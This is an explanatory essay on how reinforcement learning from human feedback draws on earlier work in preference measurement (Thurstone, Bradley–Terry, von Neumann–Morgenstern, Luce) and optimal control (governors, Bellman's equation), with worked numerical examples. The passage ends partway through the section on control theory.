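# How feedback, preference and value became separate parts of reinforcement learning from human feedback

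## The training pipeline and the ideas it combines

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a machine learning system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it mainly for large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. It suits tasks where nobody can write a rule to score the output but most people can say which of two outputs they prefer.

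After pretraining, its first and longest stage of training, a language model can continue a text but cannot reliably answer a question. In an example from Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a pretrained model received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" and continued with George W. Bush, before moving on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. A model with further training named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. RLHF is one part of that further training. It drew most of the attention after the release of ChatGPT, but is now used alongside other methods, such as imitating good answers and practicing on mathematics problems whose solutions a program can check.

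Most of the ideas and methods RLHF uses predate it. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* traces RLHF to three areas: the study of preferences in philosophy, psychology and economics; optimal control and reinforcement learning, which supplied methods for maximising a number; and modern deep learning. Whether and how these ideas became separate enough to combine is disputed, and the dispute is hard to follow without understanding the method.

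### One prompt and two answers

Lambert's textbook gives two answers to someone who tells a chat assistant that they are panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. Both offer much the same advice. The blunt one tells the person that they will be fine and should practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one acknowledges that the situation is stressful, suggests practising once and choosing one or two main points, and then recommends rest.

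In the first step, a labeller, usually a paid contractor, reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better answer. If the labeller picks the warm answer, the developers have a record that it was preferred, but no grade and no reason. They need many such records. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts with *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, who built OpenAI's InstructGPT models, report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that they asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers at a time, because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. Their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a second labeller might well have preferred the blunt answer.

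The second step fits a reward model to the comparisons. A reward model is a trained predictor that supplies the reward, the number that a learning system receives for what it does. Developers usually make one from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs a single number. They run the warm and blunt answers through it, along with every other pair in the collection, and adjust it until the preferred answer in each pair tends to score higher. The warm answer might end up at 1.3 and the blunt one at 0.2 (these figures are invented). Under the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, that gap of 1.1 means that a labeller would choose the warm answer about three times in four. Only the gap between scores matters, so Stiennon and colleagues could shift their scale so that the summaries written by Reddit users averaged zero.

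This step gives developers a score for answers that no labeller has read. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well such scores predict the choices of new people. They divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and predicted the choices of the fifth. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose choices had been used in training. The difference is small, and 69.6% is not far below the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other.

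In the third step, the developers train the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The policy is the system in training, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action in a given situation. Here the situation is a prompt and the action is an answer. The policy produces an answer to the panicking presenter, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that score better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. A penalty discourages the policy from moving too far from its starting point. After many prompts, the policy will tend to answer worried people warmly, in wordings that no labeller compared. No person judges the answers during this step, and Ouyang and colleagues ran it on about 31,000 prompts without human labels.

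Other developers adopted the method because of its results. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred the summaries of a fairly small RLHF model to human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues reported that labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

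Authors number the same steps differently. Ouyang and colleagues count training the policy to imitate labellers' written answers as the first stage, and the comparisons and the reward model together as the second. Stiennon and colleagues also start from a policy trained by imitation, but do not count that training as a step.

### Words that carry more than one meaning

Several fields contributed to this pipeline and each brought its vocabulary along, so that a single word can refer to quite different things.

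In control engineering, feedback is a measurement of a system's output that returns to its input to correct it. A thermostat, for example, uses a reading of the room temperature to determine whether the heater goes on. A reading of 65°F is too cold only because somebody set the target at 70°F. Human feedback already includes the evaluation, because it is a person's judgement of an output, stored as training data. It may also arrive long before anyone uses it. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, sent comparisons to their labellers in large batches and retrained their models on the results.

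The third step of RLHF contains a feedback loop like a thermostat's, in which each answer produces a score that changes later answers. The score comes from the reward model, so people enter the loop only if developers collect new comparisons of the updated policy's answers and retrain the reward model. Both teams describe this repetition as part of the method. But most of the comparisons used for InstructGPT involved answers from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, so the "human feedback" in the name mainly describes the data.

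A preference is a comparative judgement or attitude that ranks one option above another, such as the labeller's choice of the warm answer. A utility is a number attached to an option so that preferred options have higher numbers. The 1.3 and the 0.2 are utilities in this basic sense, and what else a utility means depends on the theory. The 1.3 becomes a reward when the algorithm in the third step uses it to train the policy. The counterpart of reward in control engineering is a cost function, a quantity that the controller should make as small as possible. For a thermostat, the cost could be the distance from 70 degrees, whereas Lambert's thermostat receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target.

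Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, argue that costs, rewards and preferences differ in kind, even though a change of sign turns a cost into a reward. In their view, the engineering tools assume a stable function, which returns the same number for the same situation and usually has a definite best solution, whereas human preferences drift over time and a model of them has no such solution. The example at least partly supports their argument. An engineer can check with a thermometer whether the room has reached 70 degrees, but no instrument can show whether 1.3 is the right score for the warm answer. A developer who doubts the score can only ask more people.

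"Value" is probably the most confusing term. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates the total future reward from a given situation. When the policy is halfway through its reply to the presenter, the value function estimates the score that the finished reply will get, and the algorithm uses this estimate to calculate whether the reply turned out better or worse than expected. Stiennon and colleagues used a separate network for their value function, which started as a copy of the reward model. Human values, in contrast, are what people consider good, right or worth caring about. A value function could predict rewards perfectly even if those rewards had nothing to do with what anyone cares about. Lambert observes that papers on RLHF use both senses without always distinguishing them.

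The developers also do not claim that the reward model contains human values. Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. In its announcement of the same models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI adds that its customers and its own usage policies also influenced them, and concedes that none of this guarantees that the models fit the preferences of any broader group.

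### Three tests of modularity

Whether the parts of RLHF are separate depends on what "separate" means, and the literature on design offers a usable definition in the idea of modularity. Baldwin (1997), in *Modular design*, describes a modular system as one whose units people design independently but which function as a whole. The designers must first agree on an architecture, interfaces and testing standards, and may then keep everything else private to each unit. Baldwin and Clark (2006), in *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems*, argue that modularity makes complexity manageable, lets teams work in parallel, and allows the system to accommodate changes that nobody foresaw.

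A part of RLHF counts as modular if it has a fixed interface and people can build it separately and replace it without redesigning the other parts. The reward model is the natural part to examine because it is trained on people's feedback and provides the reward used to train the policy.

The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling* that it takes the place of the environment's reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, so existing algorithms can use it as they would any other reward. This format is fixed, but the meaning of the number can differ between reward models. Two reward models might favour the same answer in every pair but put different gaps between the scores, and the size of those gaps affects the algorithm in the third step.

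If the reward model and the policy are constructed separately, a team should be able to build the reward model with no knowledge of the policy beyond the interface. Lambert and colleagues describe the reward model as "independently trained", and the two need not match in size. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models for policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. But the two are still connected in how they are built. Stiennon and colleagues started both from models that had learned to imitate the same human summaries, and the answers their labellers compared included some sampled from the policy. Ouyang and colleagues chose the reward model's size partly because the largest reward models trained unstably, which made them a poor basis for the value function.

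A householder can lower a thermostat's target from 70 to 65 without changing the heater. For RLHF to allow the same kind of replacement without redesign, a developer would have to be able to swap one reward model for another, run the same algorithm on the same policy and obtain a system that works. This requires the new scores to be reliable for whatever answers the policy comes to produce. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty in the third step, one of which was that it keeps the policy's outputs close to those on which they had trained the reward model. The reliability of the scores therefore depends on the policy's behaviour, but the interface does not record that dependence.

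Developers can ask a language model to read two answers and pick the better one. This model can replace the labeller with little change to the rest of the pipeline, but it can't directly replace the reward model, which has to give a score to a single answer.

These tests check whether components are separate, but people may still conflate the ideas behind them. A program may keep the reward model and the policy in separate files while the people who wrote it treat preference, reward and human values as the same thing.

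### Five views

There are at least five answers to the question of when the ideas behind RLHF became separate enough to combine.

1. Preferences became usable numbers between 1927 and 1959, when psychologists, statisticians and economists worked out how to derive scores from comparisons and choices.
2. Goals came apart from controllers between 1943 and 1998, as engineers and computer scientists learned to specify what a machine should achieve independently of how it achieves it.
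3. People became the source of reward between 2000 and 2017, when researchers began to infer rewards from human behaviour and judgements instead of writing them by hand.
4. Language models made the assembly practical between 2019 and 2022, by providing policies and reward models that could handle ordinary text.
5. Engineers joined the ideas without ever separating them in meaning, so that the combination works as software while its concepts remain entangled.

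The four views with dates are interpretations of the historical record. Few authors argue for a particular date, and the years mark the works that best fit each view, so most of them could shift slightly without weakening it. The claim that the meanings never separated has more definite advocates. Lambert and colleagues argue that RLHF inherited explicit and tacit assumptions from control theory and the study of preference, and that the tensions between these assumptions remain unresolved.

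The views that date the decisive work differently do not strictly exclude one another, since each is about a different obstacle. Anyone who thinks the work was complete by 1959 has to explain why decades passed before anyone trained a policy on human comparisons. If everything depended on language models, the question is what they added to a method that researchers had already used on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017.

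## First view: preferences became usable numbers, 1927–1959

RLHF converts labellers' choices between answers into differences in score. For example, choosing a warm answer over a blunt one might become a difference of 1.1. On the first view, the hard part of RLHF was finding a principled way to make this conversion without knowing what went on in the labeller's head. Psychologists, statisticians and economists had found several ways by 1959. People's judgements could then be used in any numerical procedure, and on this view the remaining work was engineering.

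The best evidence for this view is that later researchers had to change little of the method. The formula that turns a gap of 1.1 between two scores into three choices out of four first appeared in a paper on chess in the late 1920s. It works the same way whether the competitors are chess players, wines or answers from a chat assistant, and no matter who judges them. The people who developed these methods made them general by leaving things out, as economists had been doing with the idea of utility for two centuries.

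### What economists took out of utility

Lambert and colleagues begin their history of measured preferences with the *Port-Royal Logic* (1662), a French textbook that advised readers to consider separately how good or bad an outcome would be and how likely it was. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli distinguished an outcome's worth from its price, using a game in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins a prize that doubles with every toss. The average winnings are infinite, yet nobody would pay much to play. Bernoulli proposed that the worth of an extra ducat is inversely proportional to the wealth of the person who receives it. Going from 100 ducats to 200 is then worth as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, and the game has only a modest value.

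Jeremy Bentham extended the measure from wealth to everything people enjoy or suffer. His unit was the faintest pleasure a person can recognise as pleasure, and he hoped legislators would act on the totals. But people had to examine their own feelings to measure them, and nobody found a reliable way to do this.

In 1906, Vilfredo Pareto argued that economists did not need quantities of utility. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent these preferences, and so do 1,000, 2 and 1. Both sets predict equally well which drink the person will buy. Economists call this kind of utility ordinal because only the order of the numbers has meaning. In a cardinal utility, the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers also have meaning.

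Economists of the 1930s drew a consumer's order of preference as a map of indifference curves, each of which joins combinations of goods that the consumer likes equally. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Paul Samuelson pointed out that these curves faced the same objection as Bentham's quantities. If economists cannot learn by introspection how a person's utility changes, many will doubt that they can learn the slopes of that person's indifference curves that way. He wrote that much of the most modern analysis still contained "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and he proposed to start from consumers' purchases instead.

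Suppose that apples cost £1 and loaves £2, and a shopper with £10 buys six apples and two loaves. Two apples and four loaves would also have cost £10, so the shopper has revealed a preference for the basket with more apples. The next week, loaves cost £3, and the shopper spends £14 on two apples and four loaves, although the first basket would have cost only £12. No fixed order of preference is consistent with both choices. Samuelson's theory rules out such contradictions without referring to pleasure or satisfaction, but it must assume that the shopper's tastes stay the same between weeks. Amartya Sen later objected to the idea that choices alone define what a person prefers.

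This approach derives utility at the end of the argument. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite set of purchases contains no such contradiction, either directly or through a chain of other baskets, the shopper could have been maximising some utility function, whether or not they had it in mind. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, Samuelson recalled that physicists can describe a ball rolling down a slope as if it were minimising a certain integral, which helps them predict its motion. He had spent much of his early career asking what economists gain from describing people in the same way.

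Historians dispute how far Samuelson wanted to take this. Stanley Wong quotes his claim to have found a "new postulational base" for the theory of the consumer, which sounds like a fresh start. But Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, reviewed Samuelson's work as a doctoral student and found him defending ordinal utility from about mid-1938. Moscati rejects the popular picture of a young behaviourist who wanted to free economics from the concept of utility. Wade Hands, a historian of economics, adds that revealed preference became a separate stage only in the 1950s. The first view can still hold despite these corrections, because it depends much more on what Samuelson's method allowed economists to infer than on what he thought of the mind.

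### Utility from choices among gambles

RLHF needs more than an order of preference. The algorithm in the third step compares each score with an expected score, which is an average, and averages of ordinal numbers are meaningless. If tea, coffee and water have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, an even chance of tea or water averages 2, the same as coffee. Utilities of 1,000, 2 and 1 give the same order, but the even chance then averages 500.5, far more than coffee.

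The way out is to ask people about the gambles themselves. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, did so in *Truth and Probability*, which he wrote in 1926. He first looked for a proposition that a person does not care about either way, such as whether a particular coin landed heads. Suppose the person prefers a holiday to a bicycle, but does not mind whether heads brings the holiday and tails the bicycle or the reverse. Then the person must consider heads and tails equally likely. Ramsey could now use the coin to compare gaps in utility. If someone is indifferent between "A on heads, D on tails" and "B on heads, C on tails", then A and D must add up to the same utility as B and C, so the gap between A and B equals the gap between C and D. Repeating such comparisons produces a scale of utility. Ramsey could then use this scale to measure how probable the person considered any other event,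 from the odds at which they would bet on it.

Ramsey thus derived both desires and beliefs from choices. He did not finish the mathematics because he thought it would be like working out to seven decimal places a result that was valid only to two. Richard Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, partly blames this gap for the neglect of Ramsey's work, and considers parts of that work better than the decision theory that followed. Another weak point is Ramsey's reliance on a proposition that the person does not care about. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, offers a new theorem that does not need one.

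John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took the probabilities as given in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which made the problem easier. They imposed conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences among gambles. Textbooks now usually state four:

1. Completeness: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: a person who prefers L to M and M to N also prefers L to N.
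3. Continuity: if the person ranks L above M and M above N, then some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M.
4. Independence: a person who prefers L to M also prefers a chance of L to the same chance of M, if the alternative outcome is the same in both cases.

The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility u such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. For a gamble that gives the outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on with the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, that average is

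U = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

Bernoulli had used the same kind of average. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* describes the two theories as formally identical but somewhat different in interpretation. Bernoulli made an assumption about what money is worth to people and worked out how they should gamble, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern started from the gambles people prefer and worked out the utility.

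For example, a woman prefers a holiday to a bicycle, and a bicycle to an umbrella. If we set the utility of the holiday at 1 and that of the umbrella at 0, we can find the utility of the bicycle by offering her a choice between the bicycle and a raffle ticket that wins either the holiday or the umbrella. If the ticket has a 90% chance of winning the holiday, she takes the ticket. If the chance is 50%, she takes the bicycle. At 70% she has no preference, so the bicycle has a utility of 0.7.

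This number helps predict choices she has never faced. Suppose the same procedure gives a radio a utility of 0.4, and someone offers to swap her radio for an even chance of the bicycle or the umbrella. The bicycle is as good to her as a 70% chance of the holiday so, by independence, the swap is as good as a 35% chance of the holiday. Her radio is as good as a 40% chance, so she should keep it.

Multiplying 1, 0.7 and 0 by 100 and adding 20 gives 120, 90 and 20, which lead to all the same predictions. The 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that the bicycle is 70% as good as the holiday. But on both scales, the gap between the umbrella and the bicycle is 7/3 times the gap between the bicycle and the holiday. Changing 3, 2 and 1 to 1,000, 2 and 1 would alter such ratios, so the theorem does not allow it.

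Von Neumann and Morgenstern expected economists to object that this was a step backwards from Pareto. They replied that people could once say only that one object felt warmer than another, until physicists found a way to put temperature on a numerical scale. The comparison is fair up to a point, but utility numbers, unlike temperatures, depend on how a person feels about risk. A more cautious woman might like the same three prizes just as much and still demand a 90% chance of the holiday before giving up the bicycle, which would give her bicycle a utility of 0.9.

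People's choices can also violate the axioms. In 1953 Maurice Allais asked people to choose between a million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing (the amounts vary between retellings). Many people who take the certain million also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Removing an 89% chance of a million from both options in the first choice gives the second choice, so under the independence axiom the two answers should match. No von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function can represent the preferences of people who choose as Allais described.

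### Scores from judgements that vary

The theorem would be hard to apply to a woman who accepted the 70% ticket on Monday, preferred the bicycle on Tuesday and took the ticket again on Wednesday. Psychologists had been measuring this kind of inconsistency since the nineteenth century. They asked volunteers which of two weights felt heavier, and used the rate of mistakes to study how finely people can tell weights apart. They needed a balance to determine which answers were mistakes.

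Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, wanted to do the same for handwriting, children's drawings and opinions, for which there is no balance. In *Three Psychophysical Laws* he noted that his method could apply to such things because it needed no correct answers, only the proportion of judgements that agreed.

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone supposed that when a person looks at a sample of handwriting, some process in them registers how good it is. He left open whether the process was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical, because his law did not depend on the answer. The process fluctuates, so the same sample seems better on some occasions than on others. A person comparing two samples picks the one that seems better at that moment. They almost always pick the better sample when the two are far apart in quality, but the fluctuations often reverse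 the choice when they are close. The proportion of times each sample is picked therefore measures how far apart the two are, relative to the size of the fluctuations.

In symbols, S₁ and S₂ are the positions of two samples on the scale, σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of their fluctuations, and r is the correlation between the fluctuations. The correlation is positive if, for instance, a generous mood makes both samples look better at once. The law is

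S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

where x₁₂ converts the proportion of wins into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution, or bell curve. If sample 1 wins half the time, x₁₂ is 0. If it wins 75% of the time, x₁₂ is about 0.67.

This equation has no solution if every pair can have its own correlation, because each new comparison adds a new unknown. Thurstone therefore added assumptions. If the correlation is the same for all pairs, five samples are enough, because they give ten equations for nine unknowns. If the fluctuations are uncorrelated and equally large for every sample, the equation reduces to S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142x₁₂. He called this version Case V and recommended it only for rather coarse work.

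Thurstone called the scale "at best an artificial construct" and spaced it so that the fluctuations would form a bell curve. This spacing is a definition, but experimenters can test it, because the spacing that produces a bell curve for one sample should also produce one for neighbouring samples. Thurstone had not yet shown that it did, and relied on how closely the resulting scale values fitted the data.

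The law originally described one judge who compares the same pair many times. Thurstone extended it to groups in which each judge sees a pair once, which is much closer to how developers collect comparisons for RLHF. He considered this safe for practical purposes, provided the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". In a split group, an item could get a middling score because one camp liked it and the other disliked it. Combining different people's judgements has deeper problems too, as Kenneth Arrow showed for rankings in his 1951 theorem.

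Thurstone also used his law to measure how serious people considered various offences. In *The Measurement of Value*, he recalls working on the equation for many months. He thought fitting an ordinary regression to the data would be unimaginative because it would have explained nothing about how people judge.

Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician, reached a similar method from chess. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), which dates his work to 1928 (others give 1929), he documented the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered in 1952. It now carries their names. Each competitor has a positive strength, τ, and the probability that A beats B is A's share of the combined strength:

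P(A beats B) = τ_A / (τ_A + τ_B)

The manual for Genstat, a statistics package from VSNi, also gives the formula in terms of λ, the logarithm of the strength:

P(A beats B) = e^(λ_A − λ_B) / (1 + e^(λ_A − λ_B))

A reward model's scores correspond to λ. The warm answer scores 1.1 higher, so its odds of being preferred are e^1.1, or about three to one.

Zermelo chose the strengths that make the actual results of the tournament most probable. Developers fit reward models on the same principle. Suppose A has beaten B in 75% of their games and B has beaten C in 75% of theirs, but A and C have never met. A's strength is then three times B's, and B's is three times C's, so the strengths are 9, 3 and 1, and A should beat C in 90% of games.

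Thurstone's Case V gives almost the same answer. A win rate of 75% puts A about 0.95 above B and B about 0.95 above C. The total gap of 1.91, divided by 1.4142, is 1.35 standard deviations, which corresponds to a win rate of about 91%. Telling 91% from 90% with any confidence would take several thousand games between A and C. The models' predictions differ more at the extremes. If C also beats a fourth player, D, 75% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives D a 3.6% chance of beating A, and Case V gives about 2.2%.

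Both models rest on the strong assumption that a single number for each competitor explains every pairing. Suppose A and C finally meet and A wins only 60% of the games. If each pair has played 20 games, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores imply that A beats B 62% of the time, B beats C 62% of the time and A beats C 73% of the time. None of these is close to the actual results. The three scores still look as precise as any others, so a developer has to compare them with the results to discover the problem.

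The model has nevertheless been useful. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* lists applications to wine tasting, university rankings, the choice of fonts and the marking of schoolwork, as well as the closely related Elo ratings in chess. It also collects several separate arguments that lead to the same formula, and adds a proof that the model is the simplest for paired comparisons under plausible constraints and an explicit measure of simplicity. This strengthens the first view, since people with different theories of judgement, or none, can use the formula. Its simplicity is a reason to try it first, but neither that nor the variety of arguments for it makes it true of any particular group of judges.

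Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, gave the formula a more general basis in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). He assumed that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever else is on offer. It follows that each option has a strength, and that the probability of choosing it is its share of the total strength of the options available. If A, B and C have strengths of 9, 3 and 1, people choose A about 69% of the time, B 23% and C 8%. A is three times as popular as B, as it would be if C were not available. For two options, Luce's rule is the Bradley–Terry model.

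The assumption fails when options resemble each other. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. Under Luce's rule, the odds between driving and taking the red bus must stay even, so the share who drive falls to a third. But the drivers would probably keep driving, and the other commuters would split between the two buses.

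In the 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden brought Luce's rule into economics and used it to study how people choose to travel. In his version, each option's utility is the sum of a systematic part and a random part, and people choose the option with the highest utility. If the random parts are independent and follow a particular lopsided bell curve, the choices obey Luce's rule exactly. This is Thurstone's construction with a different curve, but Thurstone attributed the randomness to fluctuation within the judge, while McFadden thought it could also come from whatever the economist had failed to observe, such as a commuter's bad knee. Each person might therefore choose consistently even though the population seemed to choose at random.

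### Two numbers from two kinds of evidence

By 1959 there were two well-founded ways to turn choices into numbers whose differences are meaningful. Both kinds of number are called utility, but they measure different things. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived theirs from choices among gambles, while Thurstone, Bradley and Terry derived theirs from how often choices between the same options vary.

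If a man always chooses the holiday over the bicycle and the bicycle over the umbrella, his choices among gambles may still give the prizes utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0. The Bradley–Terry model gives him no usable scores, because an option that never loses has infinite odds of winning, so the fit pushes its score up without limit. If a labeller picks the warm answer three times out of four, the Bradley–Terry model gives a gap of 1.1 between the two answers' scores, but the labeller has no settled preference from which to construct a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

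The gap between two answers' scores reflects how reliably people tell the answers apart, which may have little to do with how much is at stake. Suppose one answer recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. Half the labellers notice and reject it, and the other half choose at random between it and a safe answer. The safe answer wins 75% of the time, for a gap of 1.1. In another pair, the only flaw is a spelling mistake that everyone sees, and the clean answer wins 95% of the time, for a gap of 2.9. Yet labellers who understood both mistakes would accept much more risk of the misspelling than of the wrong dose. Whether such a score can properly serve as a reward is a separate question.

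Lambert and colleagues observe that the social sciences seldom settled their theoretical disputes about measuring preferences, though each agreed on methods and developed its own vocabulary. This weakens the claim that preferences had become numbers by 1959, at least in any single sense. But the first view concerns usable numbers, and people can use a method without agreeing on what it measures. Statisticians could fit the Bradley–Terry model to wines or chess players whatever they thought about utility.

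### Scores without anything to use them

If the decisive work was complete by 1959, supporters of the first view must explain why it took so long for anyone to train a machine on human comparisons. They can point to the amount of calculation required. Thurstone complained that his full equation was awkward for a large number of samples and made the arithmetic of constructing a scale almost prohibitive, and developers of RLHF work with tens of thousands of comparisons. Faster computers alone would have solved that problem.

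These theories would not have supplied the rest of the RLHF pipeline, because they all assume that the options already exist and somebody chooses among them. Zermelo's method and the basic Bradley–Terry model score each player from that player's own results, so neither can score a newcomer who has never played. A policy in RLHF keeps writing new answers, so developers need scores for answers that nobody has compared.

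These theories also describe choices that do not affect later ones. The woman in the raffle receives her bicycle and has nothing further to decide. A language model writes an answer in steps, and each early sentence limits what it can sensibly write next, so a good score for the finished answer does not show which steps deserved credit.

Above all, these methods derive numbers from behaviour. Samuelson's shopper buys apples, and the economist finds a utility function that fits. In the third step of RLHF, developers start with the numbers and change a machine's behaviour until it earns higher ones. Nothing in Thurstone, von Neumann and Morgenstern, or Luce explains how to do that, so a raffle organiser who knows that the bicycle is worth 0.7 still has no procedure for finding a better prize.

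## Second view: goals were separated from controllers, 1943–1998

On the second view, the hard part of RLHF was finding behaviour that earns a high score, a step that the theories of choice leave out. People have long made machines that pursue goals, but for most of that time the goal was built into the machine, so a device that regulated an engine's speed could do nothing else. Between 1943 and 1998, engineers and computer scientists learned to write the goal down separately and give it to a general method, after which RLHF needed only a new source for the score.

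The best evidence for this view is the third step of the pipeline, where the algorithm works the same way whatever the score measures. That algorithm descends in part from one that learned to balance a pole on a cart. The period begins with a 1943 paper about purpose in machines and ends with the 1998 textbook in which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought the methods of reinforcement learning together.

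### Goals built into machines

The governor of a steam engine is a pair of heavy balls on hinged arms, which the engine spins. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. When it slows down, they drop and open the valve again. The weight of the balls and the proportions of the linkage determine the speed at which the engine settles. Some governors overcorrect, so that the engine's speed swings more and more widely instead of settling. In 1868 James Clerk Maxwell showed how to tell from the equations of motion whether this will happen.

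Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, used the same principle in 1927 to steady the amplifiers on long telephone lines. He subtracted a small fraction of each amplifier's output from its input. If an amplifier multiplies a signal by 100,000 and the circuit feeds back 1% of the output, the overall amplification is 99.9. If ageing tubes cut the 100,000 to 50,000, the overall amplification is still 99.8. The goal, an amplification of about 100, is set by the components that fix the 1%.

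The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow used feedback to define purpose in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They argued that purposeful behaviour requires signals from the goal that correct the movement towards it. By this standard a torpedo that seeks its target behaves purposefully and a clock does not, even though its maker had a purpose for it. They also described patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water to their mouths, much like an engine with one of Maxwell's unstable governors.

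Engineers could now discuss a machine's purpose without making any claim about its mind. But the goal was still a particular state, such as a speed or the position of a ship, and the machine acted to reduce its distance from that state. A thermostat, for example, can be set to a temperature but not to a trade-off between warmth and the gas bill.

### Costs instead of set points

Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) distinguish tracking from optimisation. A tracking controller keeps a system close to a reference, as a thermostat does. In optimisation, the designer chooses a measure of the system's behaviour and looks for the controller that minimises or maximises it. Engineers began to call this optimal control in the late 1950s.

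For example, suppose that a pump controls the water in a tank. Let x be the distance of the water level from its target, in centimetres, and let u be the change that the pump makes in an hour. The distance an hour later is

x′ = x + u

For each hour, the designer sets a cost of

x² + ρu²

The first term penalises a wrong level and the second, weighted by ρ, penalises pumping. The controller should minimise the total penalty over all future hours. The best rule is to correct a fixed fraction of the error each hour, which engineers call the gain.

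If ρ is 1, the best gain is 0.618. When the water starts 10 cm too high, the pump brings it to 3.8, 1.5 and 0.6 cm above the target after one, two and three hours. If ρ is 10, the best gain is 0.270, and the distances are 7.3, 5.3 and 3.9 cm. With the same tank, pump and calculation, the designer got a gentler controller by changing one number in the cost.

A designer who thought only about the target might correct the whole error in the first hour. With ρ at 1, the cost would be 200, compared with 162 for the best rule. With ρ at 10, it would be 1,100, compared with 370 for the best rule.

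Paul Werbos, in *Stable Adaptive Control Using New Critic Designs*, points out that tracking is a special case of this approach, because the designer can choose the tracking error as the cost. The outcome then depends on how far ahead the controller counts that error. In his example, a fisherman with complete control of a lake has a quota. The fish population suffers a minor setback and he misses the quota, so he fishes harder the next month. That closes the gap but leaves fewer fish, so he has to fish harder still, until there are none left. Every month he did what would most reduce the next month's error. If he had minimized the total error over all later months, he would have accepted a poor catch and let the fish recover.

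### Bellman's recursion

Adding up the later months is difficult because each decision affects all those that follow. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) repeats a calculation by the mathematician Richard Bellman. A process with ten stages and ten options at each stage has ten billion combinations to check. At one a second, this would take 2.77 million hours, or more than 300 years.

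Bellman avoided this with his principle of optimality. Whatever the first decision is, the remaining decisions must be the best ones from the point it leads to. He could therefore start with the last decision and work backwards.

In a chain of three states, A leads to B, B leads to C, and leaving C brings a reward of 10 and ends the process. The discount factor is 0.9, which means a reward counts for 0.9 as much for each step it is delayed. The value of C is 10, the value of B is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the value of A is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Each calculation covers a single step, but the value of A reflects a reward two steps further on.

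Suppose A also has an exit that gives a reward of 8 immediately. Since continuing is worth 8.1, the best policy is to continue. If the final reward were 9 instead of 10, continuing would be worth 7.29, and the best policy would be to take the exit. The method for finding the best policy is the same in both cases.

Most problems also involve chance. A Markov decision process is a model of sequential choice made of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The value of a state s then satisfies the Bellman equation:

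V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a, γ is the discount factor, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The sum is the average value of the next state, and the maximum picks out the best action. If the problem has costs instead of rewards, the maximum becomes a minimum.

The same equation gives the gains for the tank, with no discounting. Suppose that the total future cost from a distance x is px², for some number p. Bellman's equation then becomes

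px² = minᵤ [ x² + ρu² + p(x + u)² ]

The best u is −px / (ρ + p). Substituting this into the equation gives p² = p + ρ, so the gain is 1/p. If ρ is 1, p is 1.618 and the gain is 0.618. If ρ is 10, p is 3.702 and the gain is 0.270.

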